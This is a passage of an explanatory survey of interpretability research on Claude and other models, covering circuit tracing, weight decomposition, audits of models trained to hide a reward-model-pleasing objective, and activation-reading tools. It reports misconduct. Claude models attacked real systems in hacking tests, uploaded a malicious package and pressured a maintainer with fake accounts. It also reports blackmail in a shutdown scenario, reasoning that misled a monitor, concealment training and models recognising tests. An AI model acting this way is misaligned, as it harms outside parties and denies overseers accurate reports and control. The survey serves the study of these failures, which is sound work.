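
Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the answer at roughly 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separation between size and last digit better than they support any exact rule for what happens when one input is missing.

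The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence for the label, because the researchers predicted the feature's effect in a very different setting.

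When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph doesn't show it. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, and learned to do arithmetic separately. The graph is incomplete, so the model may have a carry step that the graph misses. But the interventions show that the model depends on the parallel paths, which its explanation leaves out.

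A wrong explanation matters more when it makes a guess look like a calculation. In another test, the problem required Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, although it is about 0.755. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

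### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

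Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated "green", it wrote one ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The same changes at other tokens did not affect the last word. The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line. For example, the "rabbit" features contributed to the model's choice of "like", which sets up the comparison to a rabbit.

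To see how general the effect was, the researchers activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model can use a planned word, but it may not always plan, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right feature.

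### What the graphs miss

These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the trouble is imperfect reconstruction. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and nobody can interpret the error terms that fill the gap. On ordinary prompts, researchers can often trace an answer despite them. But when Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings, error terms made up nearly everything in the graph at the disguised words. The model refused the request, but researchers could not tell why from the graph, which is a serious weakness for safety work.

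Freezing attention leaves another gap, because a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The same problem would arise with the GPT-2 circuit. That circuit mainly directs attention to Mary, so a graph that took the attention as given would mainly show that "Mary" in the answer came from "Mary" in the prompt.

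Feature splitting is also a problem with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all 12. They work around this by grouping features by hand, which takes time and depends on judgement. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

AI agents might take over some of this work, but it is hard to test how well they do it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the GPT-2 name-finding circuit by referring to published work, which the model wrongly credits to Anthropic. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

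### Tracing since the first graphs

In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Two months later it published a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these explanations to the graphs (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*).

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) examines how to tell similar features apart. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, they found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mostly to later features for software colour codes, so the researchers asked the model for the code for green. Suppressing the second feature then made the model give the code for blue.

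They then tested whether such connections help in general. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features within each of ten groups by how likely each was to change an answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Information about later connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests caution about labels based only on what activates a feature.

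The difference can matter for safety. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it. Activating that feature made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown, while activating the others did not.

### Splitting the weights

An attribution graph explains one answer at a time. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation of the weights could also cover prompts that nobody has traced. Parameter decomposition is an attempt at such an explanation. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The model needs only a few of these components on any one input.

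The same matrix can be split in many ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The right split depends on the inputs the model receives. If they are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split is better, because one of its components does nothing on each input. If they are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the second is better for the same reason.

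Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this idea more practical. An earlier method had cost too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. In the stochastic method, a second network estimates how important each component is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad m_c\in[g_c,1]$$

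Here $v_c$ is the direction that component $c$ reads from, $u_c$ is the direction it writes to, $g_c$ is its importance and $m_c$ is the random number. The model's output should stay about the same, and as few components as possible should count as important.

The random numbers help reveal components whose effects cancel out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a simple test. Removing only one changes the score, which random removal will reveal. In tests on toy models with known mechanisms, the method identified those mechanisms better than its predecessor had.

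Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. About 10,000 components remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

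In a separate comparison, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers made room for eight times as many, while transcoders used more features whenever they had room for them. The stable count is an important advantage because it suggests that the number of components reflects the model more than the researchers' settings.

The method also works on attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other components of the same kind had little effect. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this mechanism into pieces.

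But the decomposition loses a lot of performance. With only the important components, the model did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. When the adversary searched for damaging removals for 20 steps, the divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions no longer had much in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but their argument doesn't settle how much it should survive. Their model is also tiny compared with the largest current ones, which have trillions of parameters.

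Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with larger models by tying each component to a feature in the activations. They tested their method on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. A language model had to pick the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same component. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with those from the adversarial method.

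In that comparison, the new method is more readable but not necessarily more faithful. Cao and colleagues train their components to reproduce the output of a single matrix. They dropped the requirement that unimportant components can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

They also applied their method to GPT-2 small and found the name-finding circuit again, this time in the weights. One component detects the repeated name, and another detects a repeated pattern. Both feed the head that turns attention away from that name. The method used no labels from the original circuit, so the match is good evidence for both accounts, although the researchers knew what they were looking for when they interpreted the components.

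## Auditing a model trained to hide its objective

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, whereas Wang and colleagues knew what GPT-2 small could do before they worked out how. The model may also behave well whenever someone tests it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit, in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it.

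### Fifty-two fictional flaws

Companies train chatbots partly by having a second model, called a reward model, score their answers. The reward model learns to imitate human judgement, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model has flaws, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

Anthropic's researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. In tests, it also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned one general objective, getting high scores from reward models, and not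 just 47 separate habits.

At this stage the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores, so the researchers trained it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures. When asked why it had put chocolate in a recipe, it would now give a vague answer about depth of flavour.

### Four teams and one secret

The four teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Only three could search a representative sample of its training data, and the teams' access to the model itself also varied. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

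All three teams with access to the training data identified the model's hidden objective, and the team without it failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the crucial training documents, which were about flaws in reward models. The researcher gave the model sentences, including one that said the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that a sparse autoencoder found in its activations. One of these features responded to the crucial documents. Once a team had found the documents, it could read the flaws listed there or ask the model for all its information about those flaws.

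Conversations with the model gave useful clues. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors started its answer with what looked like its private notes on what not to mention, and it sometimes went on to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models. In later tests, researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, and when it wrote as the user, it eventually asked about the behaviour it was supposed to hide.

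### How much did looking inside help?

Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first when the winning team seemed to have read a secret directly from the model's activations, but they then found that a semantic search located the crucial documents just as well without using the audited model. Semantic search ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. The sentence about concerning behaviours worked as a query because both it and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly.

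The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from the strange behaviour. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette found only more recipes. But while the model was writing the omelette recipe, features for reward model flaws were active alongside features for cooking. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

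The training data therefore contributed most to solving the case, while the internal evidence was most useful for linking that data to the model's behavior. This conclusion depends on a single team that had to work without the data, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. It also says the work does not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

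Outside auditors often have no access to a model's training data, so they need tools that work without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a tool that translates activations into text. In a test, these agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without its training data.

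### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is too few to compare auditing tools properly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They taught each behaviour to four models, two using conversations that demonstrated it and two using documents that described it. They then trained one model in each pair not to confess using a weaker method, which only rewarded evasive answers, and the other using a stronger method, which also penalised confessions.

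The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
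| Chat, plus writing as the user with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answer with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. The helper was a second model that wrote many different prompts for the agent to try. All the tools in the table are black-box except steering, which changes the model's activations.

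The five white-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

These results give serious reason not to assume that access to a model's internals makes an audit better. But the comparison was not quite even, because the helper could write prompts suited to the agent's suspicions, while the sparse autoencoder and two other white-box tools only analysed activations from 50 generic prompts. If a model behaves oddly only when discussing AI regulation, the relevant features may never activate on those prompts.

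Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which gave good evidence on their own did not always help the agent, because it used them too little, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better auditor might get more from the same tools.

How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success more than the choice of tool did. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0% and the four groups are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

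### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has the model from before its final training can look for what changed. Researchers have used *AuditBench* to test two such methods. The white-box method, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. This can isolate the implanted behaviour, which suggests that such training leaves a concentrated trace in the weights.

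In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals neuron by neuron, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. They studied models with backdoors (behaviours that a particular input triggers), models whose narrow training on bad behaviour had made them misbehave more widely, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Fine-tuning mostly seems to reuse functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model can still help explain the fine-tuned one.

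Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from models. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, so a model could pass a knowledge test and still contain the facts. This is a good reason to look inside a model even when its answers seem safe.

### When Claude attacked real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic described three incidents at first and later found a fourth.

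In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

The models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that real targets were part of the simulation, so Anthropic's first explanation was that they seemed to believe it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task.

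The best evidence for this came from experiments on Mythos 5's behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. If a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

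An unmistakable message that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue the attack.

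Claude Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation. It attacked a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and it plainly stated in its reasoning that the company was real. More proof that the company was real made no meaningful difference. But a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently treated the company as part of the exercise and did not check whether it had permission.

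The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident that month. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. They had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs.

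UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that, in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

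### What the internal evidence added

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, points out that investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to this, and it misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

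Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The other translates activations into sentences. Of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 had translations suggesting the environment was real.

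This is weak evidence of hidden doubt. The first difference is small, and the translation tool can make things up. Interpreting the second result would also require knowing how often the tool produces such sentences when a model really is in a simulation. Some translations of the model's later answers described it as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that this may only describe what those answers visibly did. Anthropic regards the internal results as inconclusive on their own.

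The internal evidence was weaker still in the incident involving an unreleased research model. The model tested whether its internet connection was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet, and broke into an outside system. The translations suggested rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its connection was real. Otherwise, Anthropic found no sign of unstated doubts in the model's original reasoning. The model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

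It is also unclear why Mythos 5 was so prone to this behaviour, and Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Anthropic had left out some exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to confidential information from Anthropic's employees.

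### Would an audit find an objective that nobody planted?

An objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. In the 2025 audit, a small set of documents explained everything the teams had to find, and Anthropic says auditors cannot expect this in practice. *AuditBench* supports this concern, because its hidden behaviours were much harder to find when no documents had described them to the model. Its fine-tuning method also limited how the weights could change, which may favour tools that look for a concentrated trace.

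The main reply is that measuring how often an audit succeeds requires knowing the right answer, and that researchers can make planted behaviours harder to find, as *AuditBench* does. Planted behaviours can even be harder to find in one respect, because researchers train the models to hide them, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four incidents.

This is a good defence of practice audits, but it doesn't justify much confidence in audits of real models. Auditors in these exercises know that there is something to find. A success rate on 56 models that all have hidden behaviours doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. In theory, someone could tamper with a model in ways that no inspection could detect.

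The incidents are a more realistic test, and Anthropic's audits before release did not predict them. The audits had detected part of the problem. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. But the auditors had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

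Anthropic has since added such exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the results are an uncertain guide to what they would do on the real internet.

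## Translating Claude's internal activity into text

The tool that turned Mythos 5's activations into sentences is one of several recent methods for describing a model's internal state in words. These methods are easiest to understand alongside the linear probe, which is older and much simpler.

### What a probe shows

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question about an activation vector $x$:

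$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Suppose a model uses two numbers to record whether a text is in French, and both are 1 for French and 0 for anything else. A probe with weights (0, 4) and a bias of −2 gives French texts a probability of $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and other texts $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, so it classifies every text correctly.

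Suppose that later layers use only the first of the two numbers. Setting the second to 0 would flip the probe's answer without changing the text the model writes, because the probe has found information that the model contains but doesn't use.

Researchers also have to know what to look for before they can train a probe. If they don't suspect that a model has mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian, they won't train a probe to detect that mistake.

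### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replaced the fixed question with any question in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training in answering questions about activations. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

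$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(0,20)$, their lengths are 5 and 20. The recorded activation shrinks to (0, 5), and the oracle continues with (3, 9).

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions that had told the model how to behave, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

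In the hardest tests, the oracle had to find information that was not in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed hidden instructions without revealing them, it scored 59% against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on open-weight models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The open-weight models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

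The oracle is therefore much better than guessing, but still usually wrong on open questions. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. It may also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word never appears in the text, but many easier tests don't.

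An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simpler recipe, rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", then repeats the question with the two words swapped in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

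### Natural language autoencoders

A question also gives the oracle a hint. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without using the activation. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, takes no question. It consists of two further copies of the model. The verbalizer $V$ reads one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor $R$ sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training lowers the average error of this round trip:

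$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which compares $L$ with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an average squared error of 10 and the round trip has an error of 3, the share is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$.

Without extra training, the copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

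The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in ordinary-looking prose. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

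False statements in the descriptions are a bigger problem. The description of a poem about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common and did not become rarer as reconstruction improved.

A false description can still be useful for reconstruction. If the verbalizer names the wrong king whenever a text concerns a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that this name stands for the dynasty. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. These rules of thumb come from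 claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows how well they apply to claims about what the model is "thinking".

Interventions provide a stronger check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the starving rabbit with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

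The result of a second test is harder to explain as just pushing the model towards a word. Opus 4.6 was given instructions with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activity and added the resulting difference to that activity, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

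The descriptions were most useful in helping to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, which nobody had understood. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The descriptions could have led to this discovery even with many details wrong, because the researchers confirmed it independently in the training data.

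The readers do less well when the auditor has no other way to confirm the leads they provide. An AI auditor with this tool but no training data found the hidden objective of the model from the 2025 practice audit in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without the tool, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### The Jacobian lens

Both of these readers are large language models, so they are as opaque as the model they describe. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead uses a calculation that a person can write down. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average over many texts (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

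They start by measuring how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and every later one. They average these effects over a thousand texts, which gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual conversion to token probabilities.

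Take a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers. Suppose that raising the first number at a middle layer by 1 raises both final numbers by 1, on average, while raising the second by 1 changes the final numbers by 1 and −1. For the activation (1, 2), the lens computes

$$J_\ell h=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The model's output weights then give each word a score. Leaving out a rescaling step, the results for three words are:

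| Word | Output weights | Score | Probability | Score without $J_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 3 | 72% | 1 |
| web | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 27% | −0.5 |
| ant | (0, 1) | −1 | 1% | 2 |

The lens gives "spider". The last column shows an older method, the logit lens, which applies the output weights directly and here gives "ant". It assumes every layer represents information in the same way as the final one, which is roughly true near the end of a model but less so earlier.

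In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens found "spider" in the middle layers when the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word appears in neither the question nor the answer, 8. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model answered 6. The lens also found intermediate results when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

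Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such exchanges produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the middle step worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, so the model seems to use the middle step to compute the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction already contains some of the answer "8".

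Like a probe, the lens can show something that the model isn't using for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" among its top words whatever the question. Swapping it for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

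The basic lens can only list single tokens, so blackmail appears as "black", and it does not show how the listed words relate to each other. In the first third of the model its readouts are mostly noise, and even in later layers some make no sense. In October 2026 Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens, which finds unstated steps more reliably. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each, and combines these into what is still one matrix per layer, giving little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readouts.

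### What the "workspace" claim means

The July paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. In that theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the directions the lens finds play a similar role in Claude.

The researchers tested the claim by splitting the model's representation of a concept into the part that a few lens directions can describe and the part that they can't. The first part accounts for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Yet when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across many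 layers. The model could still classify a text's sentiment, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero.

This is good evidence that a small part of the model's activity matters far more than the rest for reporting and reasoning. It is not evidence that Claude experiences anything, and the paper takes no position on that. The theory also relies on signals that loop back in the brain, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, nevertheless see several close similarities to the human workspace. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, cautions that the space the lens defines only approximates whatever space the model uses.

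### When a model recognises a test

Text readers matter for safety partly because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests that year. The model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took its activations on a prompt about being in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, which gave them a direction. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, Sonnet 4.5 seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could look for misaligned behaviour again.

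Gurnee and colleagues later measured the effect of a similar change in one scenario, where Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction.

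| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
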